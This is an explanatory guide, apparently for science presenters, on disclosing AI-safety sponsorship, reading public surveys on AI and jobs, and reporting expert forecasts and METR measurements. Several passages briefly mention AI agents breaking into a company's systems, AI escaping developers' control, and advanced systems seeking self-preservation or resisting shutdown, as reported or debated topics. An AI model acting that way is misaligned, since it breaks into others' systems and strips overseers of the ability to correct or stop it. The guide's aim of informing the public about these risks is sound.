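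The offer Sabine Hossenfelder says she refused fails on almost every point, because the lobbying firm hid its client and had picked her sources in advance. Picking the sources may be the worst part. She could have spotted a bad sentence in a script, but a presenter who reads only what the sponsor sends may never learn that other researchers disagree.

A presenter also needs the freedom to criticise the sponsor, in the same video if necessary. She might accept that AI could escape human control but think the sponsor's proposed law is a poor answer. If the contract stops her from criticising the law, viewers will take her silence for agreement. Even without such a clause, a presenter who depends on one group to fund her next three videos may hold back criticism she expects it to dislike.

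How a sponsor calculates the fee also matters. Model Republic found a 2023 copy of the terms used by Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm, which paid creators for "conversions" such as clicks, sign-ups or donations. On those terms, a creator earns more by frightening or angering people into clicking. A safety group that paid per petition signature would create the same temptation, which a fixed fee avoids.

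### Hank Green and ControlAI

ControlAI sponsored *We've Lost Control of AI*, an episode of Hank Green's SciShow that cites the 2023 public statement on the risk of extinction from AI and sends viewers to ControlAI at the end. *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), an angry essay on fromjason.xyz by a writer who otherwise seems fond of Green, objects that the whole video was an advertisement, whereas an ordinary sponsor supports a video the channel wanted to make and gets a slot in the middle.

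That goes a little too far, because Green has also made unsponsored videos on the subject and is clearly interested in it. But the distinction is sound. When a company that sells website software sponsors a video about whales, viewers have little reason to wonder whether the company influenced the facts about whales. ControlAI paid to draw attention to the episode's subject, so viewers have more reason to ask who shaped the episode.

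The essay's best point is that Green read the 2023 statement aloud almost in full but left out "extinction", which was also missing from the video's description. He may have wanted to spare people some anxiety, or he may have been uncomfortable with a claim he personally doubts. Neither reason makes the edit a good idea, because Green was relying on the signatories' authority and viewers came away thinking they had signed something milder. He could have read the full sentence and then said where he differed.

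In his statement to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Green said that he wants viewers to hear a variety of views on AI and that he takes all of them seriously. His unsponsored interviews support this. But he put them on his personal channel, and someone who saw only the SciShow episode would have heard ControlAI's case without learning that the presenter doubted its most serious claim. Saying so in the episode would have taken ten seconds. It might also have made the warning more persuasive, because viewers would have had less reason to think he was just promoting the sponsor's view.

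### Payments for the opposite message

Build American AI pays for messages that favour the industry. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described it as an offshoot of Leading the Future, the political fund that opposes AI regulation, that would promote federal rules over state ones. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that can campaign on issues without publicly naming its donors. By August 2026 it had about $50 million in cash and was about to start a campaign on data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

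Build American AI's work with creators became public through a Wired investigation, which The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* summarises. In the first of the campaign's two stages, lifestyle influencers posted cheerful messages about American innovation. Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, published one on 1 April that was labelled as an advert but didn't name who had paid for it. Someone later edited the post to add that she was proud to work with Build American AI.

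The second stage was about China. Marketing agencies offered creators $5,000 for a TikTok video and suggested a script in which the speaker has just learned that China is trying to overtake the United States in AI. She warns that China could get her and her children's data and take American jobs, and ends by saying she is on the American team. The words "just learned" are a small deception because they make a paid message sound like something a friend found out that morning, which is the impression that makes parasocial attachment useful to an advertiser.

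Critics of the campaign had accuracy problems too. In *ICYMI* (2026), the advocacy group The Tech Oversight Project attacked a "dark money network" it said was funded by OpenAI, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI and Palantir denied funding either Build American AI or Leading the Future. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* is more careful. It lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife as donors to Leading the Future, which had given $500,000 to Build American AI by the end of 2025. A presenter should say that OpenAI's president gave money, since his donation is not the same as one from the company.

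Some campaigns pay for both the article and the post that recommends it. Model Republic examined influencers' links to AI stories and found that four of the five articles they promoted on Trending Politics, a conservative site, were marked there as sponsored. A follower might see someone she likes sharing what appears to be independent journalism, when an advertiser has probably paid for both. Only three of the articles promoted across at least two dozen AI campaigns took a cautious or pro-safety position. The evidence for payment is indirect, since it rests largely on tracking addresses hidden in the links. Urban Legend, the firm that appears to have organised the campaigns, declined to comment.

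### What the rules require and what a label does

Britain's advertising code requires adverts to be obviously recognisable as adverts. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission expects anyone who endorses a product to clearly disclose a payment that viewers wouldn't expect. The FTC's rules deal with commerce, and it's much less clear how far they apply when somebody pays a creator to promote an opinion about AI policy. Chmel and colleagues note that the Federal Election Commission doesn't require disclosures that would show what creators were paid in the 2024 campaign, so nobody has a reliable total. A presenter who does only what the law demands may therefore tell her audience very little about who pays her.

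A label can also satisfy a platform's rules without helping the viewer much. YouTube's standard notice says that a video includes paid promotion but not who paid for it, and Strahle's original post left out the same information. In a shampoo advert, the bottle usually makes the payer obvious. But a chip company, a political fund, a safety group or a government could be paying for a video about China and AI, and a viewer would weigh the message differently in each case.

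In experiments with product advertising, disclosure generally helps people recognise an advert and makes them somewhat more resistant to it. If viewers believe a message less once they know who paid for it, they were relying on a false impression before, so this resistance doesn't justify a vague label, though some sponsors will think it does. A presenter who hides a payment also risks viewers learning about it later from a journalist, when the concealment has itself become news. It is hard to know how these effects balance for a trusted science presenter talking about AI, and the product studies don't settle it.

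Newspaper disclosures are a good model. When The Philadelphia Inquirer's article on AI safety creators mentioned the attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, it included a short note that the Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI. The note named the company and appeared where a reader might need it. A presenter could do the same aloud by saying, "ControlAI paid for this video. It wants governments to restrict advanced AI. It saw the script, and I had the final say." If someone else had the final say, she should tell viewers who it was.

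### Do extinction warnings help AI companies?

Critics can accuse even a fully disclosed video from a safety group of serving the AI industry's interests. They argue that talk of machines powerful enough to end the world makes the machines sound impressive, which is good for business, and draws attention away from harms that AI is causing now. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, called such talk a "ghost story" that distracts from the problem regulation needs to solve. The critics' most concrete argument is that if governments required a licence to build advanced AI, a rich company could afford the lawyers, while the developers of free, openly available models might have to stop.

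fromjason.xyz makes all of these arguments against Green and ControlAI, and quotes the YouTuber Carl Brown, who said the group felt to him like "a propaganda arm of the AI industry" after it approached him about working together. The essay also says that the 2023 statement is not the document that multiple Nobel Prize winners signed. But Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis both signed it, and both won Nobel prizes the following year. The essay is right, however, that heads of AI companies signed too, at a time when some of them were asking lawmakers for limited regulation.

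The industry's political funds make a similar charge against AI safety advocates. They say "doomers" promote rules that would favour Anthropic, whose early investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, replies that advocates aren't raising the alarm to help the laboratories. Industry spending gives his reply some support. When Leading the Future launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it would support politicians friendly to AI and try to block burdensome rules. If warnings about extinction were simply good for the industry, its investors would have little reason to spend so much fighting the people who make them. Many of those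 people also want a halt to work on superintelligence, which would stop the companies from building the product they hope will make them the most money.

Anthropic is a harder case. Transformer points out that the only disclosed donor to Public First Action, which presents its campaign as a fight against "Big Tech", is Anthropic, then worth $380 billion. Kokotajlo himself sees a "real risk" that many in AI safety are too cosy with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. So the charge can be fair against a particular group or bill, but it is a poor explanation of the movement as a whole. It also doesn't show whether AI is dangerous, since a company that profits from a warning may still be right.

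A presenter can deal with much of this by being specific. If she supports licences, she can explain how they would affect small developers and say which large companies want them. If her sponsor has donors with shares in Anthropic, she can mention that before a commenter does.

### Green's apology

In the summer of 2026, Green faced a dispute over trust that didn't involve a sponsor. In a video about human language he said "I appreciate the pushback", a phrase chatbots use a lot, and some fans concluded that he was reading an AI-written script. *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* (Cobb, 2026) describes how the dispute spread to other creators, who began arguing about when to use AI and how to disclose it.

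The fans were wrong about the line, which Green said he had come up with himself while talking to his guest. But he admitted that he had used ChatGPT to research the video, and in a longer Reddit post he wrote, "I have been relying too heavily on AI as a research aid" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m mortified’: YouTube star Hank Green apologizes for ChatGPT overuse*). The tool quickly found him papers he hadn't known about, but it had kept him from finding his own way into a subject. He called his relationship with it "not healthy", according to Scientific American's *Science YouTuber Hank Green used AI to research his videos*.

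The changes he announced were mostly about speed. He would pause videos on his personal channel and two daily word puzzles he produced, and make videos more slowly from then on. He also wanted to be able to guarantee that his words were his own. He didn't give up AI altogether, and described himself as "not a pure AI-hater".

Slowing down is a sensible response, since Green blamed pressure and haste for the problem, but viewers can only check whether he posts less often, not how he chose his papers. They would learn more from a short note under each video listing the AI tools he used and what he used them for. Scientific American also spoke to other science presenters, who had different views on using AI. Raven Baxter, a molecular biologist, prefers to ask other scientists when a topic is outside her field. Joe Hanson, who hosts Be Smart on PBS, has used AI to work through complex topics.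 He thinks no single rule would suit every audience, but says presenters must be honest with their audiences and listen to the reaction.

Presenters who cover AI safety have an extra reason to say when a chatbot chose their reading. A chatbot that chooses the reading has some of the influence a sponsor would have by choosing it, and in this case the chatbot, ChatGPT, belongs to OpenAI, one of the companies the video is about. That doesn't mean ChatGPT slants its answers in OpenAI's favour. But a presenter who learned about OpenAI mainly from ChatGPT should expect viewers to ask about it, and should read the original documents before they ask.

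### Checks for a viewer or funder

A viewer can learn a good deal in a few minutes:

- Find the name of whoever paid, then look up who funds them. If the trail ends at a nonprofit with secret donors, assume that somebody with a stake is speaking and that you don't know who.
- See whether the presenter says anything the sponsor would dislike. One awkward sentence is a better sign than a long promise of independence.
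- Look for the same claim in her unsponsored videos. A view that appears only when somebody is paying deserves suspicion.
- Search for distinctive phrases. If five strangers have all "just learned" the same thing in the same words, they probably had the same script.
- When she quotes a public statement, read the original. It's usually short.
- Ask which companies would gain from the law or petition at the end, and which would lose.

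A funder has more control and should commit itself in writing:

- Ask what the presenter believes before discussing money, and don't hire her to say something else.
- Let her choose her sources and have the final say. Limit your comments to errors of fact, and let her publish them.
- Pay a fixed fee that doesn't depend on views, clicks or signatures.
- Require her to name you aloud near the start, and publish a list of your main donors that she can link to.
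- Allow her to leave out your petition, or to disagree with it on screen.
- Have her disclose any AI tools she used in research, especially when the video discusses the company that makes them.
- Don't make the next grant depend on whether she praised you in the last video.

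## Finding out what the audience already expects

Most viewers already think AI may take jobs, so a presenter who spends ten minutes persuading them of this has probably wasted the time. The same viewers may not know that an AI system can do more than answer questions. It helps to find out both before writing a script. National surveys give a rough starting point, which the presenter can correct by asking her own viewers a few questions.

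### What national surveys have found

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 adults. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs, 10% expected little difference and 14% weren't sure. The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%.

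Pew also asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. In 2026, 52% said it did, up from 37% in 2021. Nearly all of that rise came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, and the overall figure has barely changed since. But between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. The national average is therefore a poor starting point for a presenter with a student audience.

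Job loss was also the most common worry in a much larger poll. Anthropic (2026) had the polling firm YouGov question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, using a list of 20 possible harms. Job loss worried 64%, and 56% worried that people would become unable to think for themselves. More people worried about criminals, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". Anthropic sells AI and uses the results to support its policy proposals, which is a reason for some caution, but the finding on jobs fits Pew's. People who used AI daily at work were less worried about job loss than people who never did (54% against 70%). This may be because people who dislike AI avoid it, so it doesn't prove that using AI reduces worry.

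AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public is. The Next Web (2026) cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. Many experts earn their living from AI, and someone can expect it to do good overall while still worrying about a catastrophe, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole gap to public ignorance.

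In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, Pew asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% mentioned chatbots and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned agents, the programs that carry out tasks by themselves. About half of adults never use a chatbot. A presenter who wants to talk about the break-in at Hugging Face therefore has to explain what an agent is before explaining what went wrong.

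Survey results also go out of date quickly. Pew finished its June interviews before news of that break-in and before AI's importance to voters jumped in September. The interview dates matter more than the publication date, which can be months later.

### Early dates and low priority

In surveys, many people seem to expect human-level AI very soon. In 2019 the research group GovAI published a survey of 2,000 Americans. Its *High-level machine intelligence* reports that the public saw a 50% chance that by 2026 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to possible digital minds, ran its survey on AI, morality and sentience (AIMS). The median American expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five.

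Anyone who took those dates literally would presumably treat AI as one of the most important issues in the world, but the public doesn't. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Two of the paper's authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants campaigners to talk about everyday harms, so the finding helps its case. But AI also ranked low in David Shor's polling, even after its jump in September 2026.

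*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of 1,026 people in Sweden, conducted between June and October 2024. Only 28.4% thought AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, which the paper treats as AGI. About one in eight expected this within ten years. Swedes may differ from Americans, but it's hard to believe that Americans expect AGI almost at once while most Swedes expect it never to come.

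### How the question shapes the answer

Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers asked. The Sentience Institute left its terms undefined to record what the public understood by them. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is nearly "general" because it can talk about any subject might answer "two years" without expecting any upheaval. The matching medians for human-level AI and superintelligence suggest that many people didn't distinguish them. The other questions in the survey may have mattered too. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a research paper on AIMS, describes 86 questions, many about whether AI has a mind or deserves moral concern. A person who has just answered dozens of these may find human-level AI easier to imagine.

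The Swedish researchers first asked whether each development would happen, and then when. The order matters because a survey that asks for a year straight away encourages doubters to name one anyway. The median answer was 11 to 15 years among people who expected AI to do all jobs, but "never" among everyone who answered. A headline writer could use either result.

The Swedish question also described a demanding outcome, because "all types of jobs" includes manual work such as plumbing. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that wording affects experts in the same way. AI researchers gave a 50% chance of machines beating people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of every occupation being automated only by 2116. More Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected AI to do every job. Some may have reasoned that a machine could outsmart people without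 being able to repair a boiler. Others probably answered each question by how plausible it sounded.

GovAI calculated the year 2026 from the probabilities people gave that high-level machine intelligence would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answers were 54%, 70% and 88%. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. This is a sensible way to compare the public with experts, but people often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, and the calculation treats those answers as forecasts. In an earlier pilot with a different definition, the median probability for ten years ahead was 44%. GovAI took the similar results as evidence that definitions didn't explain why the public gave earlier dates than experts, but we'd also expect similar results if many people were guessing.

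Fixed answer choices can make opinions look firmer than they are. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. About two thirds said AI would reduce employment. But when people described the effects of automation and AI on work in their own words, only 37% of the answers were pessimistic, and 30% amounted to "don't know" or made no clear point. Given three possible answers about how language models work, only 24% chose the correct one, prediction. Random guessing would have done better, so many people must have had the wrong idea rather than no idea.

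People also tend to agree with whatever a questioner puts to them. In AIMS, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when asked about opposition instead. Those figures total 108%, so the wording must have made some difference. A campaigner could accurately quote the first figure, and an AI company the second.

A precise question can even reverse the usual finding that the public expects faster progress than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The public's median was 2037, seven years later than the experts'. Opinion may have shifted since 2023, and the samples differ, but it's also harder to give a casual answer about a specific test than about "AGI". A script shouldn't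 say that the public expects AGI in two years, or expects slow progress, without including the question people were asked.

### Why people who are worried still rank AI low

Vague dates explain only part of the puzzle, because many people also say they are worried. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several polls in which around 60% of respondents were concerned about losing control of AI. But it is easy to say so in a poll, and the same person can be concerned about twenty other things. When people have to rank their concerns, they must weigh AI against things like rent and war.

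People also expect AI to harm society more than it harms them. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2023), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, found that most of the Americans and Germans they surveyed saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported the same split among American workers. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 31% on themselves. People can hold both views without being in denial, because if AI eliminated one job in ten, nine workers in ten would be right to think they'd keep theirs.

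People who rank AI low among their concerns may still worry about its effects. Trippenbach and colleagues think people see AI as one of several pressures making life less stable, along with economic and social change. If so, a viewer who ranks unemployment near the top of her list and AI near the bottom may already be worrying about what AI will do to her job. This is their interpretation, but it's a good reason to ask viewers about work directly instead of asking how important AI is.

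Concern also rarely turns into action. Battiston and colleagues offered people a choice of petitions about AI and automation. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did when given the link. Some of the drop was surely because people had to leave the survey and go to another website. Even so, a presenter shouldn't assume that viewers who tell her they're worried will do anything about it.

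### Why a stated date is not preparedness

A survey of when people expect human-level AI won't show how prepared they are for it. Suppose two viewers both answer 2030, but only one is prepared. The unprepared viewer means a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes. She hasn't thought about what it would change, and she would give another year tomorrow if a friend sounded confident. The prepared viewer means software that could do most of her office's work. She knows the date is uncertain, has found out which of her tasks AI can already do, and reads independent tests before believing a company's announcement.

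A third viewer might say that human-level AI will never come, but have learned to check suspicious voice messages and have asked her employer how it plans to use AI. She is better prepared for the next two years than the first viewer, though she may be wrong about the longer term. A video that only changes the first viewer's answer from 2030 to 2028 doesn't help her prepare.

### Testing whether nearer dates matter

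The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how people respond to different forecasts of when AI will replace workers. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The forecasts differed only in when this "transformative AI" would arrive: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no forecast.

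Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's. They also rated their confidence in these estimates, their worry about job loss, and their support for policies such as retraining, limits on automation, and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody). According to construal level theory, people think about near events more concretely than distant ones, so the 2026 forecast should have had the strongest effect.

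The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern about job loss or support for the policies. As a group, people who read any of the forecasts were more concerned about technological unemployment than those who read none, but their policy preferences didn't change. The university's later announcement, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. The announcement's title overstates the finding, which was that dates made little difference to worry. Pew's surveys show that most Americans do expect job losses.

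The researchers suggest that people worried more about 2060 because it was easier to believe, but the experiment didn't test how credible people found each forecast. Their explanation seems plausible, since in March 2024 a claim that machines could replace nurses within two years must have sounded absurd to many people, whereas almost anything might happen in 36 years. Also, when one group's result is statistically significant and two others aren't, the first effect isn't necessarily larger, and showing that it is would take a direct comparison between the groups. A presenter therefore shouldn't conclude that distant dates are the best way to get people worried.

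Models and opinion have both changed since then. Recent models can finish some tasks that take a person a working week. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans expecting fewer jobs rose by seven percentage points between August 2024 and June 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. People who have already been surprised may take an early date more seriously now. But anyone who remembers the earliest forecast has a reason to discount the next one, because 2026 is nearly over and schools and hospitals still employ teachers and nurses.

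Any particular date could therefore have quite a different effect today. The finding on policy is more likely to hold, because Menon and Zhang say it fits a larger body of research in which making a risk feel closer didn't necessarily increase support for action against it. Repeating the experiment with 2028, 2032 and 2060 would test this. Until then, a presenter has little reason to choose the earliest forecast she can find in the hope of moving people.

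What viewers already believe may matter more than the date. Arntz and colleagues gave some participants research-based information about the likely effects of automation on work. The information reduced their concerns overall, but their responses depended on what they had expected. The same video could reassure one viewer and alarm another, which is a good reason to ask viewers first what they expect.

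### Five questions to put to viewers

Suppose a biology presenter is planning a video about AI agents and work. A week before she writes the script, she posts a link to a short anonymous form, without saying what the video will argue:

1. What is the first kind of AI that comes to mind?
2. Over the next 20 years, will AI lead to more jobs in your country, fewer jobs, or not much difference? What do you expect for your own job?
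3. Will AI ever be able to do nearly all the work people do on a computer, as well as a skilled professional? If so, when, and how sure are you?
4. In the past six months, have you done anything because of what you expect from AI? What was it?
5. If you read tomorrow that an AI system had escaped its developers' control, where would you check whether it was true?

The first two questions draw on Pew's, so she can compare the answers with national figures. Pew Research Center (2026) publishes its exact wording and varies whether "more jobs" or "fewer jobs" comes first, because the order can affect the answer. She should do the same if her form allows it, and offer "not sure" for the second and third questions. Before posting the form, she could try it on five people and ask what they took each question to mean. If two of them think "work people do on a computer" includes watching films, she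 should reword the question.

The replies won't represent all her viewers, since the keenest will answer first, and even 2,000 replies wouldn't fix that. She should use the replies to find misunderstandings, not to announce that "60% of my audience" believes something.

If most people answer the first question with "ChatGPT" and almost nobody mentions an agent, the video should start by showing an agent at work, perhaps booking a trip or fixing a piece of software, before it discusses losing control. If most people mention killer robots, she'll need a different approach, because viewers may expect the danger to have a physical body.

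On the second question, suppose three quarters of viewers expect fewer jobs but only a fifth expect to lose their own. She can skip arguing that AI threatens employment and spend the time on what might change inside ordinary jobs. She shouldn't tell viewers that they're fooling themselves, because many of them may be right about their own work. If the two figures are close, her audience may be illustrators or translators who have already lost income, and a general explanation would seem late to them.

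For the third question, she should first count the people who say no or aren't sure, then look separately at the dates given by those who say yes. Many answers at exactly five and ten years, mostly from people who aren't very confident, suggest guessing. A small group that is certain about 2027 deserves more attention, since its members may have mistaken a hedged forecast for a deadline.

The fourth question shows whether expectations have led to useful action. Someone who expects enormous change within two years and has done nothing may feel helpless, or may not believe the date. Someone who has tried an AI tool at work and asked a manager about the company's plans is better prepared, whatever year she gives. If even a few viewers say they've left a degree or stopped saving for retirement because they think the world is about to end, the presenter should rethink the script, since a frightening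 video could lead others to do the same.

For the last question, "I'd wait to see whether several newspapers confirm it" is a reassuring answer. "I'd ask ChatGPT" is less reassuring, particularly if the story is about OpenAI. Some people will write "nowhere, they all lie". In Anthropic's poll, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts. Viewers like these may trust a company's warning less than one from an outside researcher who has examined the same evidence. If many people write "I'd wait for your video", they trust her, but relying on her is a problem if she is away when the story breaks.

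## Stating what is known, what is disputed and how fast change may come

Viewers who wait for a presenter's video before believing a story about AI are trusting her to have checked it. She can't rerun an AI company's tests or judge its training methods. But most checking is reading, and a presenter who has used sources carefully in videos about volcanoes or vaccines already knows how to do it.

### Trace each claim to its source

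News reports often leave out a figure's definition, date or limits. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* told a general audience that, according to METR, AI gets "twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), made the narrower claim that the length of the software tasks leading models succeed at half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A model that can handle a task twice as long isn't twice as good at law, or even at programming. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes a worse misreading, in which people took the paper to confirm that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years.

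Academic papers can pass on old figures too. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives 2061 as the median answer when the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people. That date matches the group's first survey, from 2016, six years before ChatGPT. In its 2023 survey the date was 2047, so a presenter who copied 2061 would be giving viewers an outdated estimate.

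It also helps to read past the abstract. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts he surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. But his table implies that at least 37% knew a little about it. The two figures can't both be right, so a careful presenter would leave the statistic out or write to Field to check it.

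The claim that models can now finish a week's work reached Faisal through The Information, so she should find the number in METR's own post, by Kinniment and colleagues, before putting it on screen. If a company has redacted the evidence, as Anthropic did with much of METR's report on its research, she can say that METR saw evidence that the public can't see.

### Separate measurements from forecasts and opinions

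One investigation can produce several kinds of claim. METR's evaluators worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, a measurement with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

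The 80% figure for AI's share of the speed-up is an estimate that the evaluators chose after weighing mixed evidence, and they called it very uncertain. Their statement that they had seen no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months is a forecast, and they weren't confident about that either. Zvi went further, writing that AI could come to improve itself without human guidance, perhaps within a year. He said that if this came so quickly, it would probably kill everyone. That last claim is his opinion, and nothing METR measured at Anthropic could confirm or refute it.

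Opinions expressed as numbers can look like measurements. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model. The figure came from interviews and informal polls on Slack. METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and one person's speed isn't the same as the whole company's. The article also mentions OpenAI's target of building an AI researcher by March 2028, but a company can set a target without expecting to meet it.

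A script can use verbs to distinguish measurements, estimates and forecasts. "METR measured", "METR estimates" and "Zvi expects" take no longer to say than "research shows". Every forecast should come with the forecaster's name and its date.

### When an outsider can draw her own conclusion

In a 2019 paper the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne described "epistemic trespassing", in which people with expertise in one field pass judgement in another where they lack the evidence or skills. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel prize for chemistry and later made large claims for vitamin C. Trespassers often don't notice that they are trespassing, because they lack the knowledge they would need to see their mistakes. Ballantyne thinks it is sometimes acceptable to cross into another field, but he recommends less confidence and more work with people who know that field. He also thinks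 anyone who claims that their skills transfer should have good evidence for it.

A presenter can safely reach her own conclusion when the question depends on something she can read or already understands. She can say that a headline misstates a study, or that a company's press release left out the study's main caveat. If she is a biologist, she can judge whether a story about AI-designed viruses skips the difficult laboratory work. When the answer depends on technical knowledge she lacks and experts disagree, she should report the arguments without declaring which side is right. Two such questions are whether today's methods can lead to human-level AI and whether an advanced system would resist being switched off. She can still say which way she leans, as Hank Green does, provided viewers know her view is tentative.

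Ballantyne also points out that many questions need evidence from several fields at once, and whether AI could cause human extinction is one of them. The answer depends on machine learning, biology, computer security, economics and how governments behave in a crisis. A machine-learning researcher who puts a probability on extinction is therefore trespassing too. The presenter can't solve this by deferring to "AI experts" on the whole question, though they do know more than she does about machine learning.

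### What AI researchers think about extinction

The most quoted numbers come from the 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents to one question estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The median was 5%, meaning half answered 5% or less, but a smaller number gave answers high enough to raise the mean to 16.2%. A campaigner could correctly quote 16% and a sceptic 5%, but viewers would learn more from hearing both, along with the finding, cited by Field, that roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

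The answers were not precise forecasts. Other researchers, asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people failing to control AI, gave a higher median, 10%, even though a narrower event can't be more likely. Most of the invited researchers didn't reply, and those who did had never seen an AI agent break into another company's computers. A presenter can use the survey as history: "In 2023, half of the AI researchers who answered put the risk at 5% or less."

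Individual estimates range much more widely. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Pairing the two makes engaging television but leaves out everyone whose estimate falls between theirs.

Field's own survey better shows what the disagreement is about. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies, mostly from academics. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. The other group saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

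The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. In Field's results, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks were generally overstated, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Viewers can hold both views too, and a script that sorts everyone into "doomers" and "deniers" leaves out such viewers.

Field found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts, and concluded that better explanation would help. The cause may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety. The safety researchers in his sample knew somewhat less about standard machine-learning methods than the others did, but there were only about ten of them, too few to say much about safety researchers in general.

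A presenter can ask one person from each camp to read her script. She should ask both of them which sentences are false, which are true but misleading, and what important point she has left out. They don't need to approve her conclusion. This works best with a rough script, which is still easy to change, and with readers who don't work for the sponsor. If they still disagree about a sentence after she has revised it, she can include their disagreement in the video.

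### Fast and slow forecasts

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive often concern different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2030 for AI that can do long software tasks, while the AI researchers' date of 2116 was for AI that can do every occupation. Someone could believe both forecasts. Before reporting that experts disagree about timing, a presenter should check that the experts are forecasting the same event.

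According to Naam, the AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025 by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, predicted that by about now models would complete software tasks that take people months, and that by the end of 2027 they would complete tasks that take people more than a year. Naam thinks this overestimates what AI can do with real research work by a factor of more than 100. He and the AI Futures Project are both making claims about the length of task that AI can finish, so viewers can see over time who is right.

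Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, shows how to state a forecast properly. In January 2026 she predicted the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that her median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March she thought this much too conservative. The working week reported in November is about 40 hours, at the top of her range. Anyone can check her forecast, unlike the claim that "AI is about to explode", because she gave a quantity, a date and a range.

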